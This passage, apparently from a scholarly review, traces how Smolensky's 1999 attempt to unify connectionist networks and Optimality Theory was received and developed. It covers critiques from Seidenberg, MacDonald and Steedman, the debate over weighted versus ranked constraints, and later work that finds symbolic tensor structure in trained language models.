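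Seidenberg and MacDonald's account of adult comprehension is also close to Smolensky's. In one of their examples, "The spy saw the cop with the binoculars", either person might have the binoculars. In samples of English, about 60% of such phrases modify the noun and 40% modify the verb. A reader who chose by the preposition alone would be right about 72% of the time, and the verb helps further. Verbs of action, like *cut*, often take a phrase naming an instrument, while verbs of perception, like *see*, rarely do. Whether the noun follows *a* or *the* has little effect on how readers interpret the phrase when the verb strongly favours one reading, but a clear effect when the verb is one of perception.

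Seidenberg and MacDonald concluded that readers combine many uncertain clues, and that the network arrives at the interpretation that best satisfies the constraints encoded in its weights. Prince and Smolensky describe harmony maximisation in almost the same terms. The two sides disagree about which constraints belong in the theory. Seidenberg and MacDonald include how often *arrest* occurs in the passive, and whether spies are likely to own binoculars. A ranking of universal constraints cannot include either fact. Harmonic Grammar could give such facts weights, so this is a stronger objection to Optimality Theory than to Harmonic Grammar.

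They also disagree about whether knowledge of language is separate from its use. Seidenberg and MacDonald objected to grammars that permit deeply nested sentences and then need a separate memory limit to explain why people can barely understand them. They wanted a system that handles all and only the sentences people can handle, with the limits built into the same weights as everything else. Prince and Smolensky thought that optimisation strengthened the separation. The harmony function assigns a value to every pattern, including patterns the network never reaches, so one can study the function apart from the search. This answer is coherent for networks that have a harmony function, but it doesn't establish that the brain's limits lie in the search and not in the function.

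Smolensky's side has a clearer advantage in explaining differences between languages. Rankings of NOCODA and PARSE, for example, predict that no language requires codas. Allen and Seidenberg's network learned part of one language and was not designed to make such predictions. Seidenberg and MacDonald suggested that languages might resemble one another because other kinds of language would be too hard to process or learn, would communicate badly, or would not have evolved. They did not work this out for any particular pattern, but it is a possible explanation of universality, which Prince and Smolensky had assumed and could not derive from networks.

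### Steedman on parsing and learning

Steedman welcomed Smolensky's work as a genuine attempt at reconciliation. In a later encyclopaedia article, *Connectionist and Symbolic Representations of Language*, he called the two approaches "clearly compatible" and thought the interesting question was which problems suit each of them. His 1999 article had already tried to answer that question for sentences.

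Most of his criticism concerned the simple recurrent network, which Jeffrey Elman introduced in 1990 and many connectionists used to process sentences. At each word, the network copies the activity of its middle layer into a set of extra units, which feed back into the middle layer at the next word. This gives the network a fading memory of earlier words. It is trained to predict the next word or type of word, and some connectionists saw a grammar emerging from this training.

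Steedman argued that such networks more closely resemble part-of-speech taggers, which are programs that use the surrounding words to label each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Taggers get more than 95% of words right without containing a grammar, though always choosing a word's most common label already gets about 91% right.

Labeling every word correctly also doesn't determine what a sentence means. "Put the block in the box on the table" can mean that the block is already in the box and should go on the table, or that the box is on the table and the block should go in it. The labels are the same in both cases, and only the grouping of the words differs. Taggers are also not accurate enough to explain human reading. Sentences in the *Wall Street Journal* samples that researchers use average about 23.5 words. If a tagger labels 97% of words correctly and its errors are independent, its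 chance of labeling a sentence of that length without errors is 0.97^23.5, or about 49%. Steedman cited a measured figure of 47.7% for a slightly less accurate tagger. People do much better, so they must be using something else.

Steedman thought readers were using meaning. Whether they stumble over "The cop arrested by the detective" depends partly on whether the preceding sentences mentioned one policeman or several. If there are several, readers need the extra words to know which one is meant, and expect them. A few sentences can reverse a preference in this way, so he doubted that readers rely on frequencies collected over years. He directed this objection at Seidenberg and MacDonald as well. Readers can infer that policemen are present without seeing the word, which makes it very hard to collect the right statistics from words alone.

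Smolensky's approach largely avoids these criticisms, because it represents structure explicitly. A tensor product gives the two readings of "Put the block in the box on the table" different vectors, and a harmony function can prefer one to the other. Steedman noted that tensor products generalise an older device called the associative net, a grid of switches that links one pattern to another. To link (1, 0, 1) to (1, 1, 0), one turns on each switch where a 1 in the first pattern meets a 1 in the second:

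| | 1 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | on | on | off |
| **0** | off | off | off |
| **1** | on | on | off |

Each switch is the product of the two numbers that meet there, which is how a tensor product combines a symbol with a position. Sending the first pattern through the grid gives column totals of 2, 2 and 0. Keeping only the columns that reach 2, the number of 1s sent in, recovers (1, 1, 0). A net can store further links on the same grid and chain them to represent nested structures.

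But Steedman warned against confusing a related memory device with a parser, a system that works out the structure of a sentence. The device stores structures that someone else has already worked out. He thought such devices would be more useful for storing word meanings, which a child could then connect to the grammar of a particular language.

Steedman placed Optimality Theory in the same part of the problem. The theory suits tendencies that have exceptions, because its constraints can be overridden by other constraints. For example, related verbs in a language tend to take their objects on the same side, but English auxiliary verbs are an exception. Steedman thought that such constraints define what a possible human vocabulary is like, and that listeners do not work through them while hearing a sentence. He therefore expected the link between Optimality Theory and networks to lie in how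 children learn language rather than in how adults process it.

Smolensky had given at least a partial answer several years earlier. In his work on formal languages, he defined the parser's problem as constructing the highest-harmony structure that contains the input. Prince and Smolensky extended this to comprehension in general. The best structure can link *him* to John in "John hopes George admires him" but not in "John admires him". On this account, the constraints determine the result of processing as well as the form of the vocabulary.

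This defines what a listener must find, but it doesn't show how a network finds it in the fraction of a second a listener has. A network can settle on a local optimum, and neither paper demonstrated one that parses ordinary English. In their 1993 manuscript, Prince and Smolensky had argued that a grammar only has to define which structures belong to which sentences, not compute them, and they saw no reason to reject a grammar because finding the optimum might be slow. That is a reasonable defence of a grammar, but accepting it means conceding much of what Steedman claimed about processing.

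The link to learning was not much better established. Smolensky and Bruce Tesar proved that a learner can find the right ranking by moving constraints down a list, but this procedure does not require a network. Steedman suggested that an associative memory might instead learn vocabularies governed by soft constraints. If it did, he wrote, the claim that the form of possible vocabularies emerges from the neural mechanism would have some force. He offered this as a direction for research and did not build such a system.

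## Later work on the article's claims, 2000 to 2026

Smolensky's article has received little direct discussion. A later paper in *The Mental Lexicon* cites it, but researchers who take up its ideas usually cite his earlier papers on networks, the 1993 manuscript on Optimality Theory, or his 2006 book with Géraldine Legendre. The popularity of Optimality Theory is weak evidence that the article was right, because a linguist can rank constraints without believing anything about networks. Evidence that networks represent symbols is also only partly relevant, because a network could represent the structure of a sentence without choosing that structure by maximising harmony.

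### Optimality Theory without the networks

The 2006 book, *The Harmonic Mind*, has 23 chapters in two volumes. It describes the brain as a network and the mind as an Optimality Theory grammar, and tries to connect the two mathematically. One of Smolensky's chapters compares connectionist and generative theories of language, as the 1999 article did.

By then Optimality Theory had already changed phonology, the study of sound patterns. Its online archive held more than 1,300 contributions by 2018, according to Pater's history of the two fields. The theory succeeded mostly for linguistic reasons. For example, it can explain a language that stresses a final syllable ending in a consonant, as in *batán*, but otherwise keeps stress off the last syllable, as in *báta*. Earlier theories described languages with on-off settings, one of which excluded final syllables from stress. That setting must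 be off to allow *batán*, but then it cannot explain why *báta* isn't stressed on its last syllable. Optimality Theory uses ranked constraints, and a word can violate a weaker one to satisfy a stronger one. A strong constraint puts stress on syllables that end in a consonant, and a weaker one keeps stress off the last syllable. The strong constraint overrides the weaker one in *batán*, but *báta* has no syllable ending in a consonant, so the weaker one determines its stress.

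This analysis does not require a network. Pater describes work combining the two traditions as largely a search for better theories of constraints in linguistics, and partly an attempt to find a neural basis for symbols.

The second of these projects went more slowly. Pater (2009), in *Review of Smolensky and Legendre, The Harmonic Mind*, admired the book but thought the link between networks and Optimality Theory was incomplete. Nobody had a network that was guaranteed both to maximise harmony and to obey strict domination. Networks could run Harmonic Grammars, however, and the book includes a network of this kind that divides Berber words into syllables. Another chapter gives a learning procedure for a network and suggests how genes might encode universal constraints. That chapter uses weighted constraints, as Harmonic Grammar does, although its title mentions Optimality Theory.

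### Why some linguists returned to weights

Prince and Smolensky had given up weights to make grammars less flexible, but Smolensky's later addition of local conjunction made rankings more flexible too.

In many languages a voiced consonant such as *d* becomes voiceless at the end of a syllable, so speakers pronounce /bad/ as *bat*. Local conjunction can derive this from NOCODA and a constraint against voiced consonants, by penalising any single sound that violates both. But if the two violations only have to occur in the same word, the theory also allows a kind of language unknown to linguists, in which the final *k* of /batalak/ causes the initial *b* to become *p*, giving *patalak*, while /batala/ stays the same.

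Pater shows that weights cannot produce this pattern from the same basic constraints. *Batalak* and *patalak* both end in *k*, so NOCODA lowers their harmony equally and cannot affect the choice between them. The result surprised Pater and a graduate seminar that was reading the book.

This restrictiveness has a drawback, because weighted grammars also cannot derive *bat* from the basic constraints. If changing *d* to *t* gains more than it loses in faithfulness, so does changing *b* to *p*, and the result is *pat*. A weighted grammar therefore needs a separate constraint against voiced consonants at the end of a syllable. Many phonologists already preferred specific constraints of this kind for other reasons. Legendre and colleagues also objected that weights allow languages to confine stress to a stretch of any length at the edge of a word. Pater replied that local conjunction allows this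 too, if one conjoins the stress constraint with itself.

Research on learning provided another argument for weighted constraints. Boersma and Pater (2008), in *Convergence Properties of a Gradual Learning Algorithm for Harmonic Grammar*, studied a learner that adjusts its weights slightly whenever the form it produces differs from the adult form. It lowers the weights of constraints that the adult form violates more and raises those of constraints that its own form violates more.

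The numbers in their example also fit /batak/. If NOCODA has a weight of 1.0 and PARSE a weight of 0.9, the learner prefers *ba.ta*, with a harmony of −0.9, to *ba.tak*, with −1.0. When the learner hears an adult say *ba.tak*, an adjustment of 0.4 lowers NOCODA to 0.6 and raises PARSE to 1.3. *Ba.tak* then has a harmony of −0.6 and *ba.ta* −1.3, so the learner prefers the adult's form.

This is much the same procedure that Rosenblatt devised for networks in the 1950s. Boersma and Pater adapted the proof that if some set of weights fits a finite body of data, the learner will find such a set. The proof assumes that each word has only one pronunciation and that the learner knows the full structure of each example.

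The original ranking procedure, which moves constraints down a list, has a similar guarantee, but it keeps reversing its rankings if adults pronounce a word in two ways. In 1997 Boersma introduced a gradual version that tolerates variation and occasional mistakes but fails to learn some languages that a ranking can describe. The weighted learner also tolerates variation and mistakes, and it keeps its guarantee for languages without variation. Boersma and Pater also ran simulations in which the learners' input lacked some of the structure. None of the methods is certain to succeed in that case, but the weighted learners succeeded more often than the ranked ones.

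### Weights and rankings in Czech

Irvine and Dredze (2017), in *Harmonic Grammar, Optimality Theory, and Syntax Learnability*, compared the two kinds of grammar on real Czech sentences. Czech allows all six orders of subject, verb and object, but speakers tend to put old information first and new information last. They used 4,955 simple sentences from the Prague Dependency Treebank, a collection of Czech text with grammatical annotations. Each subject, verb and object in the collection is labelled as new information, old information, or old information that contrasts with something else.

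Their grammars had twelve constraints, such as "object last" and "old information first". They used 2,955 sentences for training, 1,000 to choose settings, and 1,000 for the final test. Always guessing subject–verb–object was right 50.3% of the time. The ranked grammar reached 59.7% and the weighted grammar 67.0%. No grammar using these labels could exceed 69.4%, because sentences with identical labels sometimes have different word orders.

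Irvine and Dredze concluded that weighted constraints did better than ranked ones because several weaker constraints can together outweigh a stronger one. In their example, the subject and object are old information and the verb is new. The ranked grammar puts the verb last because it ranks "new information last" above the other relevant constraints. In the weighted grammar, "new information last" and "verb last" have a combined weight of 10.39 + 3.40 = 13.79, while "old information last" and "object last" have 9.36 + 8.63 = 17.99, so the object goes last. Subject–verb–object is the most common order for these sentences.

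Their published counts suggest a different explanation. Another ranking of the same constraints does as well as the weights: "contrasting information first", "old information first", "object last", "subject last", then "verb first". The table compares this ranking with the other grammars. The training figures for the three grammars come from applying each to the published counts, using the first of three published sets of weights.

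| Grammar | Training sentences correct | Test sentences correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always subject–verb–object | 50.0% | 50.3% |
| Ranking the learner found | 57.8% | 59.7% |
| Weights the learner found | 65.8% | 67.0% |
| The alternative ranking | 66.2% | – |
| Best possible | 68.1% | 69.4% |

Boersma's gradual ranking learner failed to find a good ranking, although one existed. Boersma and Pater had already reported that this method could fail. Its main mistake here was to rank "new information last" too high. The resulting ranking predicts subject–object–verb order when the subject is contrastive, the verb is new and the object is old, but none of the 193 such sentences in the training data has that order.

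The Czech study is therefore not evidence against strict domination, although it shows a weighted learner succeeding where a popular ranked one failed. That advantage may not last. Irvine and Dredze cite work by Giorgio Magri showing that any learning procedure for weights can be adapted to rankings. But strict domination still has no basis in the network mathematics, and in this case weights describe the language about as well as rankings do.

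### Whether children need the constraints in advance

Optimality Theory gives the learner its constraints in advance. *Connectionist approaches to generative phonology*, by Alderete and Tupper, surveys task-based models in which grammar is instead a by-product of learning to recognise and pronounce words. One such model, by Mary Hare, learns to turn the idea of a word into a sequence of sounds, and in doing so learns a pattern in which the vowels of a word must resemble one another.

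In 2013, Alderete and Tupper also built a network with Stefan Frisch to test whether a learner could discover a constraint from data. Arabic tends to avoid roots in which neighbouring consonants use the same part of the mouth. Some of the network's hidden units, which lie between input and output, came to behave roughly like the constraint linguists had proposed for this pattern. However, the units were sensitive to context and allowed exceptions, whereas the linguists' constraint is simple and general. The network did not model speaking or listening, so it did not show how such knowledge could arise from either.

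Networks of this kind have trouble with patterns that depend on two things being the same. If they learn that AA, DD, ZZ and GG are acceptable and that AZ, EG, FE and SP are not, most will reject EE, because E appears in the bad examples EG and FE but in none of the good ones. People generalise correctly in experiments on comparable patterns. A network can too if its designer adds a way to copy sounds or check whether they match.

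This suggests that a learner needs some built-in structure, though not necessarily a list of constraints. In his history, Pater similarly expects a successful theory of language learning to include a neural component and probably structured representations, but he is much less sure that it will need constraints specified in advance. He points to a 2008 model by the linguists Bruce Hayes and Colin Wilson that selects its own weighted constraints as it learns what words can sound like.

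### Gradient Symbolic Computation

Networks that contain Optimality Theory's constraints can require a wider range of processing speeds than neurons allow. A neuron needs about a millisecond between firings, and many language tasks take seconds. Alderete and Tupper estimate that the slowest process in a realistic network can therefore take at most 100,000 times as long as the fastest. Tupper and a colleague found in 2012 that networks like the one for Berber syllables exceed this limit. The Berber network had only a handful of constraints, and the problem gets worse with more constraints.

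Smolensky's later work on harmony maximisation uses Gradient Symbolic Computation, in which symbols can be partly active. A network might pass through a blend of *ba.ta* and *ba.tak* before settling on one. In *Discrete symbolic optimization and Boltzmann sampling by continuous neural dynamics*, Tupper, Smolensky and Cho (2018) analysed a network with an extra kind of harmony that penalises blends. The penalty grows during the computation while randomness decreases. They proved that, with suitable timing, the network is almost certain to end up very close to the form with the highest harmony.

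This work continues the 1999 programme most directly, because its network implements a Harmonic Grammar. The proof addresses the risk of the network getting stuck at a local maximum. It takes the weights as given, so it doesn't explain how a child learns them or why they should form a strict ranking. Although suitable timing exists for the search, a brain might not be able to finish it as fast as people understand speech.

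### Symbolic structure in trained networks

In 1990 Smolensky suggested that networks might one day learn tensor product representations by themselves, though he thought the learning methods of the time were too weak. He returned to the idea with R. Thomas McCoy, Paul Soulos and Tal Linzen in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (August 2026).

A simple example of their method uses a small network that reverses lists, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. The first half of the network converts the list into a vector, and the second half produces the answer from that vector. The researchers wrote an equation that builds a tensor product representation of the list and applies one further linear transformation. They adjusted the equation until its results were as close as possible to the network's own vectors, then replaced the first half of the network with it. When positions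 were counted from both ends of the list, accuracy was at least 99.98% in each of ten networks.

An equation that ignored position failed at this task, but worked well for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter. The researchers also tried identifying each letter's position by its two neighbours, as Rumelhart and McClelland had done in their past-tense network. This did worse than counting from both ends, even though it used 729 positions instead of 21. The method's success therefore depends on more than the size of the equation.

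The researchers next studied seven large language models, which are networks trained on huge amounts of text. They trained a separate network to recover a sentence from the vector each model produces for the sentence's final full stop. For sentences like "The spy helped the poet", the equation's vectors worked perfectly. For longer sentences with more varied structure, positions counted from the two ends of the sentence worked better than grammatical positions such as "subject". The models' vectors seem mainly to record word order.

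The most demanding tests used GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks: doing arithmetic, solving syllogisms, predicting the output of computer code, making sentences passive, changing their tense, and turning them into questions. At every layer, the researchers replaced the model's vectors for the variable part of each problem with vectors computed from equations. The best equations used positions specific to the task, such as "adjective describing the object". With these equations, average accuracy was never more than 2.36 percentage points below the unmodified model's.

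They also edited the vectors directly. To move *polite* from the object to the subject of "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the product for *polite* in its old position and added the product for its new one. The model's output should then match its output for "The polite economists stopped the tourists".

| Edit to GPT-OSS's vectors | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Change one number in a sum | 97.8% |
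| Move a letter from one list to another in computer code | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 89.2% |
| Average over all 31 kinds of edit | 90.3% |

These results are relevant to Fodor and McLaughlin's complaint that the parts of a tensor product exist only in the theorist's calculations, because replacing one part changes what the model does, usually as the calculations predict. Fodor and McLaughlin had also argued from the fact that a network need not use the same vector for a word in every position. To test whether networks do, the researchers fitted equations to examples that left out certain combinations, such as *scientist* as a subject, and then applied them to sentences that contained those combinations. In most cases, though not for arithmetic in GPT-OSS, the equations still worked much better than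 they could have if the network encoded each combination separately.

This still falls short of the systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted explained. The researchers withheld the combinations from their equations, but the networks' training data may have included them. Studies from 1998 to 2025 have found that networks often handle new combinations badly. Najoung Kim and Linzen, for example, trained networks on sentences in which *hedgehog* was always the subject, and the networks often made mistakes when it became the object.

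The method is also limited because the researchers had to propose the positions themselves, and a successful equation may include distinctions that the network does not make. The language models were also trained on far more words than a child hears, all produced by people or other systems that may already use symbols. Their success does not show that a child could develop the same structure from ordinary experience.

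McCoy and colleagues interpret their findings in line with Smolensky's 1988 position that networks follow symbolic descriptions approximately. One result fits this view especially well. The network that recovered sentences from GPT-OSS's full stops was trained only on vectors from the model's middle layer, yet it was right 71% of the time with the model's vectors and 96% of the time with the equation's versions of them. The researchers think the network had learned to rely on a symbolic pattern that the equation reproduces exactly and the model reproduces imperfectly.

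The paper's evidence supports an assumption that the article's programme depends on, that a network can represent grammatical structure, but leaves open how the network selects one structure over another. The paper does not test whether these models choose sentences by maximising harmony, or whether anything in them corresponds to a weighted or ranked constraint. It cites Smolensky's papers of 1987, 1988 and 1990 but not the 1999 article.
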